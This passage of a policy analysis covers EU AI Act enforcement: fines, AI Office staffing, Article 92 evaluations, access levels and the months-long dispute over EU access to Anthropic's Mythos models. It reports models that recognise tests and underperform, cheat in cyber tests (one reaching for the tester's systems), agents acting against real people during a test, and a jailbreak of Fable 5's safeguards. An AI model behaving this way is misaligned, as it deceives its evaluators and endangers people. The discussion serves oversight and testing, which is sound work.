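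This makes a false answer a serious risk, even for a company that has done nothing else wrong. Suppose a whistleblower reports that Alder tested its model for six days, not the 20 days claimed in its Model Report. The Office asks Alder, which repeats the figure of 20. Six days might have been enough under the Act, which sets no minimum, and the Commission might have found it hard to prove otherwise. But the Commission can still fine Alder for the false answer, which it can prove from Alder's testing records alone.

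When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company has made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice. The Act also refers in passing to a "periodic penalty payment", normally a sum that grows for every day a company fails to comply, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power to impose penalties mentions only fines. A company that refused to hand over its model might therefore face a single large fine instead of a daily penalty, and could decide that the delay was worth the fine.

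### Review by the EU courts

A company can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which have *unlimited jurisdiction* over the amount and can cancel, reduce or increase it. For other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, the courts review whether the Commission acted lawfully and can annul the decision, but they do not replace it with their own. A challenge does not automatically suspend an order. The company has to ask the court separately for a suspension and show that the matter is urgent.

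The first cases will probably be slow and expensive, because no court has yet interpreted words such as "adequate" in Article 55. The Commission has reason to choose a clear breach for its first fine, since losing in court would weaken every later request and order. Other companies would have reason to wait for the judgment before making expensive changes.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

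The unit that handles the safety of advanced models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It has to read companies' frameworks and Model Reports, check their answers, follow up on incidents and prepare evaluations. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and the Office's lead scientific adviser, advises it on testing, and members of the Scientific Panel can help with individual cases.

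Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the policy organisations behind the November open letter, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. This is more than four times the size of the safety unit, although the comparison is rough because other parts of the Office also deal with these models, for example on copyright. Christoph also points to a shortage of independent evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models, which a larger budget would not quickly solve. The Omnibus has since given the Office many AI systems to supervise as well.

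The closest comparison is with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms. The team enforcing that law was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases. The platforms' duties began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. It issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost two years after that case began.

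If the AI Office worked at the same speed, a case that opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028. By then, the model would probably have several successors. More staff would help, but much of the delay comes from the rights of defence and the need to prove a breach. Commitments and interim measures are therefore much more useful than a fine when a dangerous model is on the market.

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a company cannot gain by basing itself in a lenient EU country. This gives the Office an advantage over many European regulators. Twenty-seven national authorities share enforcement of the GDPR, for example, and critics have accused some of them of applying it inconsistently or with too few staff.

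### Is the threat of enforcement enough?

One view is that the AI Office's powers look strong on paper but will be hard to use, because companies know far more about their models than the Office's few dozen officials do, withdrawing a model from the market would hurt European customers, and imposing a fine could take years.

The opposing view is that the Commission rarely needs to go that far. Christoph argues that platforms which might have treated the Digital Services Act as a formality changed their approach once they saw the Commission requesting information and opening cases. He offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, because a company that expects detailed questions has a reason to keep proper records, and its compliance staff have a stronger case for funding.

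The duties achieved little in the year before enforcement began, when companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. By August 2026 many companies had published only sketchy information about their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv, although some of them may have had only older models, which have until 2027 to comply. Even so, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies. It has not said how many then published a summary, which would be the simplest measure of whether the threat of a penalty works.

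The threat of a fine should work best where compliance is cheap. Publishing a summary, for example, costs little compared with a fine of €15 million. The threat is less likely to make a company delay a major launch. If Alder had a turnover of €50 billion and saw a one in ten chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost would be €150 million, or about a day's revenue. That would not persuade it to postpone a launch by a month for more safety tests. The threat of losing the European market might, since withdrawal would cost Alder €10 billion a year if a fifth of its sales came from the EU. But Alder would also know that the Commission was reluctant to cut off thousands of European businesses.

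Binding commitments are the most promising way around this problem. They cost the company less than withdrawal and take effect sooner than a fine. Their value depends on the wording, and Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. The Office would have little to enforce if Alder promised to "strengthen external testing", but it could easily check a promise to give two named outside laboratories 20 days with each new model before its release.

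## What access to a model can the Commission demand, and is it enough to test one?

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model, rather than rely only on what the provider says in reply to a request for information. The provider must give the Office access to the model.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model. The Office can check whether a provider of any general-purpose model complies with the Act if the answers to a formal request for information were insufficient. It can also investigate a model with systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, without requesting information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which has no veto.

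According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about their models' attacks on outside organisations, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. That alone would not justify a compliance test, because Article 92 refers to information gathered through formal requests. If the companies' replies to formal requests are also inadequate, the Office can test the models for compliance.

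As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92. The Act does not require the Commission to announce evaluations, so one could have started without outsiders knowing. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned evaluations among the powers it could use, as Cornelißen reports.

### What the Commission can ask for

The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the program that trains and runs a language model. On its own, it shows fairly little about what the model can do, because the model's abilities depend mostly on its parameters, or weights.

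The European Commission's procedural regulation of 2026 is much more specific, listing the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees, and more if necessary. Developers had some warning, since the draft rules already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

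This list has a firmer legal basis than the power to impose interim measures, but the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights if it only wanted to know whether the model reproduces copyrighted songs.

Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, which affects how long testing takes. If testers give a model ten six-hour attempts at each of 50 practice networks, the attempts total 3,000 hours. That takes 125 days if the company allows only one attempt at a time, or two and a half days if it allows 50 at once.

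The company may also have to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train its next model to pass.

### What testers learn from each level of access

Access is *black-box* if testers can only send the model questions and read its answers, and *white-box* if they can also examine its weights and internal calculations. *Grey-box* access is in between. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get only black-box access through an API.

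| Access | What testers can find out | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | What an ordinary user can get the model to do, and how well the safeguards work | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| A version without safeguards | What the model does when it has no trained reluctance to help | Cheating, or deliberate underperformance |
| Internal reasoning and logs | How the model reached a result, including signs that it cheated or suspected a test | Anything the model does not write down |
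| Weights | Patterns in the model's internal calculations, and what it could do after further training | How well filters and account monitoring outside the model work |

Testers who have a model's weights still need access to the ordinary product, because they cannot tell from the weights alone whether the company's filters would stop a criminal.

Alder, the invented company from the earlier examples, reported that its model broke into 12 of 50 practice networks (24%) when tested without its safeguards. Alder applies stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 30%, or 20% with its safety margin. Suppose the Commission runs its own test on 50 similar networks.

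*Queries only.* The model refuses to attack 40 of the networks, breaks into two and fails on eight. Its success rate is 4% if the testers count refusals as failures, and 84% if they count them as successes. Developers face the same choice in their own tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra. This is the cautious option, since it may overstate a model's abilities but will not hide those the model refuses to use. With a range from 4% to 84%, though, the testers learn very little about how well Alder's model can hack.

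*A version without safeguards.* The model now attempts every network and breaks into 12, or 24%. This matches Alder's own result.

*Internal reasoning and logs.* Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and the logs record each action they take. The testers read both and discover that in three of the 12 successes the model had found the password in a file left there by mistake, so only nine of the 50 attempts (18%) were real successes. In eight of the failures, the model wrote that this was probably a test and stopped trying. If it could have succeeded in all eight, the correct figure would be 17 out of 50, or 34%. The model's true success rate could therefore be below Alder's stricter limit or above both limits.

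*Weights.* The testers look for a pattern in the model's internal calculations that appears when it classifies a task as a likely test. They suppress the pattern and repeat the eight abandoned attempts, and the model succeeds in six. This brings the total to 15 out of 50, or exactly 30%, so Alder needs its stronger safeguards even without the safety margin. The testers could also train the model further on examples of hacking, as a thief with a stolen copy might, to see how much it improves. Suppressing an internal pattern is still experimental and can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so they should treat the 30% with some caution.

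Fifty networks are also a small sample. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the test, 12 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 14% to 37%, at the 95% confidence level. The testers would need about 280 networks to reduce the uncertainty to five percentage points either way.

METR had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results of its preliminary test of OpenAI's o3. It described the test as "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 might have underperformed on purpose. The Future of Life Institute concludes that METR could not have detected this without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

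### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Commission is unlikely to test every advanced model itself. For most, the main independent check is the outside evaluation that the Code of Practice requires of its signatories. This requirement was one of the Code's more controversial provisions.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the rules require companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and to give them adequate access. This can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality.

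A company can do without outside evaluators if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. If it cannot find any, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. But a company could also rely on it after starting its search late or offering unattractive terms, so the AI Office would have to examine how hard the company tried.

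The Code also has rules on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers can give the model better tools, more time to reason or further training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). They can also allow several attempts, which makes a considerable difference. A model that breaks into a particular network on one attempt in ten would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 41% of the time. Anthropic, for example, reported how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once in five attempts at some of its biological tests.

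Thorough elicitation takes time because testers have to design their own methods, find bugs and rerun the tests. It also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. A company that pays its evaluators and decides what access is "adequate" can limit the staff time and the delay, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason not to complain. An evaluation under Article 92 avoids this conflict of interest because the Commission chooses the testers and the level of access.

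The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, has no legal power to demand access. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that oversight then depends on the company's good faith instead of on a regulator.

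### Who can test for the Commission?

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, under EU procurement rules, or by directly appointing members of the Scientific Panel. With a standing list, it would not need a new search each time a model caused alarm.

When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier appointments to test models for the Commission. None of these automatically excludes an expert. Excluding everyone with such ties would be hard to manage, because the organisations with the most experience of testing advanced models have usually gained it by working with developers. The Commission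 could instead accept an expert who had worked for one of Alder's competitors but not for Alder, though Alder might then worry about keeping its secrets safe.

Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment. The company can submit reasoned objections, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

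Testers have to contain the model as well as protect the information. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, started to monitor tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October.

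The Commission's experts would face the same dilemma. A model tested without an internet connection cannot attack a real hospital, but it also cannot look up a newly published software flaw as a criminal would. A safer test may therefore underestimate what the model could do outside the test. The experts can partly compensate by copying useful websites into the test environment.

### Models that recognise a test

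Even unlimited access would not guarantee reliable test results. A test is meant to predict how a model will behave in real use, and it fails to do so if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The model might refuse a dangerous request it would otherwise carry out, or hide an ability that would lead its developer to restrict it.

In December 2026, UK AISI published new evidence on *monitorability*, the extent to which people or other AI models can catch a model doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of advanced models. It reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Monitors typically review both a model's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them (UK AISI,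 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

This weakens the third level of access in particular. In the Alder example, the testers noticed the eight abandoned attempts only because the model had written down its suspicion. If it had kept the suspicion out of its written reasoning, it would have appeared to fail, and the testers would have recorded a lower score without any sign of a problem. They would have had to search its internal calculations without knowing which failures to examine. This is a strong argument for asking for the weights when a test is meant to rule out a serious danger.

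Models also cheat in tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its cyber tests and treats the amount it finds as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some cases. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

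Testers can make their tests more realistic, mix them with ordinary tasks, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of how it behaves for customers, but none of these methods is certain to work. If a model scores high for a dangerous ability and the testers have ruled out cheating, that is good evidence that it has the ability. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, and becomes weaker still as models get better at recognising tests. The Commission could therefore use its own test quite confidently to demand stronger safeguards, but should be more cautious about using one to declare a model safe.

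### Who checks the company's figures?

The AI Office has so far relied on companies' own figures and limits. Martino Lena argues that several of the choices behind those figures and limits are judgments about how much safety is enough, even though they look technical. Besides the treatment of refusals, she points to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though the company had found the model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying good behaviour as the main safeguard. Better tests could inform that decision but could not determine how much uncertainty was acceptable.

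She proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which companies make such judgments. Companies would remain free to decide as they liked, but would have to state what they decided at each point and on what principles. The Office could then compare the answers and question the outliers. For refusals, this would at least keep one company's 4% and another's 84% from looking comparable. It would not show whether either company had reported its results correctly.

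The open letter of November 2026 addresses that problem more directly by asking the EU to check companies' claims about computation and test results itself. Three policy organisations sent it to the European Council, the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argue that the risks changed dramatically in 2026, as models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and attacked European computer systems. They want the Commission to follow its information requests by evaluating models and, where necessary, fining companies and removing models from the market.

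Checking how much computation a company used is mainly a matter of comparing records. Suppose Alder reports that it used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, on 10,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed. Training should have taken about 117 days. If electricity records show that the chips ran at this rate for 180 days, the other 63 days represent about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Alder might have used them for experiments and safety tests, which do not count towards the legal threshold, and officials could check this against its training logs. They would need records from the data centre as well as from Alder, since a company hiding a training run could also leave it out of its own logs.

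To check test results, officials have to repeat some of the tests. If the model's true success rate were 24%, as Alder reported, it would break into six or more of ten new networks less than 2% of the time, so six successes would be a good reason to look more closely. But a repeated test can miss the same things as the original. A model that deliberately underperformed for Alder might do the same for the Commission, and the matching scores would create false confidence. The EU therefore needs people who can design new tests as well as repeat old ones. With such a small safety unit, the Office would have to choose which claims to check, and random checks would probably deter false claims better than trying to verify everything.

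### Trade secrets and the risk of theft

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. Every evaluator with access to a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Source code and training records may contain methods that took years to develop. Even the model's written reasoning is valuable, because a competitor could use it to train its own model.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to ask only for information that is strictly necessary. The same duties apply to its independent experts, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. These rules deal reasonably well with deliberate disclosure, but if a company's model weights were stolen and already circulating, a fine or a lawsuit would do little to repair the harm.

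Disabling logging stops a company from reading the Commission's tests, but also makes it harder for the company to notice when someone is copying the model's weights. The Commission and the company could agree to log who connected and how much data left the company's systems, but not the questions and answers. This would fit the regulation, which allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the evaluation requires.

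A more general solution is for testers to work on the company's own computers, so that the weights never have to leave. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which would make such access permanent. Officials would then have to check that the model they tested was the one customers use. They could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one taken from the company's live servers. The Commission's right of access to the hosting infrastructure should allow this.

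## Why did EU bodies wait months for access to Claude Mythos?

Claude Mythos is a series of Anthropic models that are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic announced the first of them, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and offered it to a small group of mostly American organisations. On 10 September, 156 days later, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to a newer version and was testing it.

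In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed once the AI Office's enforcement powers under the AI Act started in August (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). But those powers serve a different purpose from ENISA's.

### Three reasons to want access

A regulator wants to test a model to find out how dangerous it is. Under Article 92, the AI Office can demand access for such a test. The office needs a version with few safeguards, and perhaps the logs and weights, but only until the test is over.

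A defender wants to find the flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. An electricity grid operator, for example, could run Mythos on its control-room software, fix the flaws it found, and repeat the search after every update. The operator would need Mythos's hacking ability intact, possibly for years, but would not need the model's weights.

Customers want to use the model for ordinary work, such as writing software or analysing documents. Safeguards against hacking make little difference to most of them, but a sudden loss of service can stop their business.

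The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate measures for each of these purposes. The Commission notes that testing a model for use in cyber defence requires different skills and resources from evaluating it under the AI Act. The public debate mixed the two purposes. When Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) demanded Mythos so that Europe could protect its own systems, officials pointed to the AI Office's powers as a regulator.

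### Why Anthropic started with so few organisations

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme through which the company shared Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

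Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public, because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and wanted defenders to fix important software before then.

This is a good argument for a small group. Each additional user raises the risk of a leak or misuse, and Europeans also benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixes its products. But it does not explain why the group was so American. A European bank running its own old software gains nothing from JPMorganChase's fixes. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, said that European banks were among the most alarmed, because a failure at one could spread to others (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

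Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, thought Anthropic might have excluded the EU because it wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He said UK AISI, the British testing institute, had a proven record, while the AI Office was an "unknown quantity". In *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, Bertuzzi (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic preferred the British institute because it has no regulatory power and so cannot penalise a company for what it finds.

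If Law is right, the EU can earn access by hiring good testers, but if Bertuzzi is right, better testers might make the companies more reluctant to grant it. Both explanations fit the AI Office better than ENISA, which has cybersecurity specialists and no power over AI developers. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed any wider release of Mythos on security grounds, which was a further obstacle for both bodies.

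### OpenAI's offer and ENISA's invitation

On 6 May the Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because it was invited at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told MEPs that her office had talked to the company but had not obtained access.

The following week, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's relations with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer a model that could find and exploit security flaws. Schaefer identifies it as ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber and lists the AI Office, businesses and governments among the intended recipients. The offer also included briefings by OpenAI's engineers. The regulator would therefore get access through the same programme as the defenders, on terms that OpenAI chose. Regnier welcomed the offer and said that the Commission had already had four or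 five meetings with Anthropic.

Commission officials then planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

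On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Some were in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Some European companies may therefore have had Mythos months before ENISA did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that each new member first had to meet the company's security requirements.

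ENISA had only an invitation to use Claude Mythos, though some newspapers reported that it already had access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the priority was to agree on terms and conditions.

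### The American ban of 12 June

Before the two sides could agree, Anthropic released Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a limited number of approved partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both products for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not tell users apart by nationality, so it shut both down for everyone (News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). Customers in Europe and America lost Fable 5 at the same time.

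The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Under its rules, sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a *deemed export*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

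The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. This would be worrying because anyone who removed those safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. According to Bertuzzi, American security agencies said in June that Mythos had needed only a few hours to find exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems.

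Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Its testers had found no method that unlocked the model's hacking abilities in general. It argued that no developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot judge which side was right about this jailbreak. But a ban based on nationality was an odd remedy, since it would not stop an American criminal from using the same technique, and it treated ENISA the same way as a hostile intelligence service.

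Commissioner Henna Virkkunen objected to this on 15 June. She wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, and remained a reliable partner. Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, complained that Europe depended on the US government's goodwill for access to the strongest models.

The ban ended in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners (Fortune, 2026), which Anthropic later described as a set of US organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's statement that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American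 interests, but did not say what the company changed.

### Where the 156 days went

ENISA did not get access when the ban ended. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to access and promised to intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Six days later Bertuzzi wrote that ENISA already had restricted access. The Commission's own statement is more reliable and fits later reports that ENISA first received the model in September.

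Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, to appear before the Parliament's committee on 14 July instead of the head of public policy the committee had asked for. Greenberg promised to work with the US government on a framework that would make access more predictable for foreign customers. Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak concluded that the company "doesn't care about Europe", as White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

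On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and said the agency had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The Commission and Anthropic had spent the intervening months negotiating how far ENISA could use Mythos (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

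| Period in 2026 | Days | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 31 May | 54 | Anthropic had not invited ENISA, and the White House opposed a wider release |
| 31 May to 12 June | 12 | The two sides had not agreed on secure access |
| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | The American ban |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | The two sides had not agreed on how ENISA could use the model |

The ban attracted the most attention but lasted only 18 days. Negotiations over terms took 84 days, more than half of the total wait. These figures are approximate because ENISA may have received the model shortly before the announcement. The ban probably also made the later talks harder. It is unclear how much of the delay was Anthropic's fault and how much was due to the EU's own preparations.

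By the time ENISA had access to Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not yet use. This may have changed on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised its access for security professionals into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and future models. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into one of these tiers, but its announcement does not mention ENISA.

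Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows the same division for the latest version. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, is for general use. Anthropic still decides which defenders qualify.

### What could the AI Act have compelled?

The Commission could not compel Anthropic to give anyone access before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It could only ask, and remind the company that it had signed the Code of Practice.

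The Act also may not have covered Mythos Preview. Most of the partners in April were American, so Anthropic had arguably not yet placed the model on the EU market. Anthropic also called the programme a research preview, and the Act exempts models still in research or prototyping.

That defence became much weaker in June, when Anthropic opened the programme to organisations in at least seven EU countries. The Act covers models supplied free of charge and sets no minimum number of customers. The partners were using Mythos Preview to protect working software, and Anthropic had announced what it would charge once their free credits ran out. It would be hard to argue that a model supplied to a German firm on these terms is still only a prototype.

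The Commission has a simpler argument for Mythos 5. European customers could use Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, so that model was on the EU market. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to investigate the model's systemic risks under Article 92. Even if Anthropic did not want the EU to have Mythos 5, the office could ask for a version without Fable's safeguards, which would be very close to it.

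The Office could use that access only to evaluate the model. It could not lend the model to ENISA to search hospital software for flaws, or make Anthropic admit a Spanish grid operator to its programme. The Act gives customers no right to a model either. Like other product law, it lets the Commission take a product off the market but not force a company to sell one.

The Commission has one possible way to use its powers to get European defenders early access. If an evaluation raised serious concern about cyberattacks, the Commission could order Anthropic to reduce the risk, and early access would arguably do so. The Commission already regards controlled access as a possible safeguard under the Act. But an order to share a dangerous model more widely would be an unusual safety measure, and Anthropic could reasonably object that it increased the risk of a leak.

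The Act gives the Commission no right of access to a model that its developer does not offer in the EU in any form. Threatening to remove a model from the European market has no effect if the developer never offered it there. A developer can therefore avoid the duties for its strongest model by keeping it out of the EU, though it loses the sales it would have made there.

American law could also have blocked access to a model that the Act did cover. If the Commission had already had its powers in June and had demanded access to Mythos 5, Anthropic could not legally have let EU officials use the model, even in its San Francisco offices, because the export order applied to foreign nationals everywhere. The Commission could have fined Anthropic for refusing, but it still could not have tested the model.

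ENISA got access 39 days after the Commission gained its powers, so the prospect of a formal demand may have helped. There is no public sign that the Commission made one, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement". Anthropic had also invited ENISA two months before the powers began, and OpenAI had offered its models without being legally required to.

### How badly did Europe need Mythos?

The practical case for access was that a model that finds flaws in hours gives attackers an advantage over anyone who needs weeks to fix them. A European operator without such a model has to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its systems. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, which suggests that organisations outside the programme had many left to find. Greenberg told MEPs that competitors would have models with similar abilities within months.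 That would shorten Europe's exclusion, but also the time it had to prepare.

MEPs also made a political case. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin argued that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

Some officials thought the importance of Mythos was exaggerated. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already fixing their software successfully with less advanced models, and that Mythos was no "doomsday". Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, urged governments not to neglect basic security. At the time, only 21 of the 27 member states had written NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors, into national law.

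De Vries and Spanou were right that lack of access to Mythos was not Europe's only weakness. Finding a flaw does little good if the operator takes months to install the patch, and the Commission expects patching to become a worse bottleneck as AI finds flaws faster. This is a reason to improve both patching and access, because operators with good procedures can make the most of a better model. They are also the kind of organisation Europe would want in Anthropic's programme.

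### What the Action Plan changes

The Commission presented its Action Plan on 7 July, a week after the American ban ended. The plan has no legal force, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, and Virkkunen said no new legislation would accompany it.

For defenders, the main measure is a *European Blueprint for structured access*, due by the end of 2026. The Commission and ENISA will write criteria for which European organisations should receive models with advanced hacking abilities, and what security they need. Developers would also tell the EU early about planned access programmes. The Blueprint will be guidance and will impose no new duties on developers.

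The Blueprint could still save a good deal of time. If ENISA could have shown Anthropic a finished security arrangement in June, they would have had less to negotiate during those 84 days. The Blueprint would do less to shorten the first 54 days, because a developer could read the criteria and still choose other partners.

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are also to build a secure platform by the end of 2026 where operators can test AI on simulated networks. Participants must pay their own costs and bring their own access keys. A power company that Anthropic has turned down therefore could not test Mythos there.

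The Commission plans to support a European centre for evaluating AI models in 2027. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Anthropic had UK AISI and the US government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and a strong European centre might receive similar invitations. But Bertuzzi's explanation suggests that a developer that wants to keep its test results from regulators would still have a reason to use UK AISI, because the European centre will support the AI Office's regulatory work.

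The Commission will explore whether member states could buy access jointly. A joint contract might get better terms than 27 separate ones, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. The Blueprint is supposed to include emergency measures for the next time a company or a foreign government cuts off a model. Switching to another American supplier, the obvious measure, would protect Europe in a dispute with one company but not from a US government decision that covers both. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that summer.

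The Commission's long-term answer is for Europe to develop its own advanced models. It expects this to cost hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The plan includes far less public money, with €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity and €100 million for strategic defence technology companies. The Record compares this with the roughly $125 billion that Meta alone was expected to invest in 2026.

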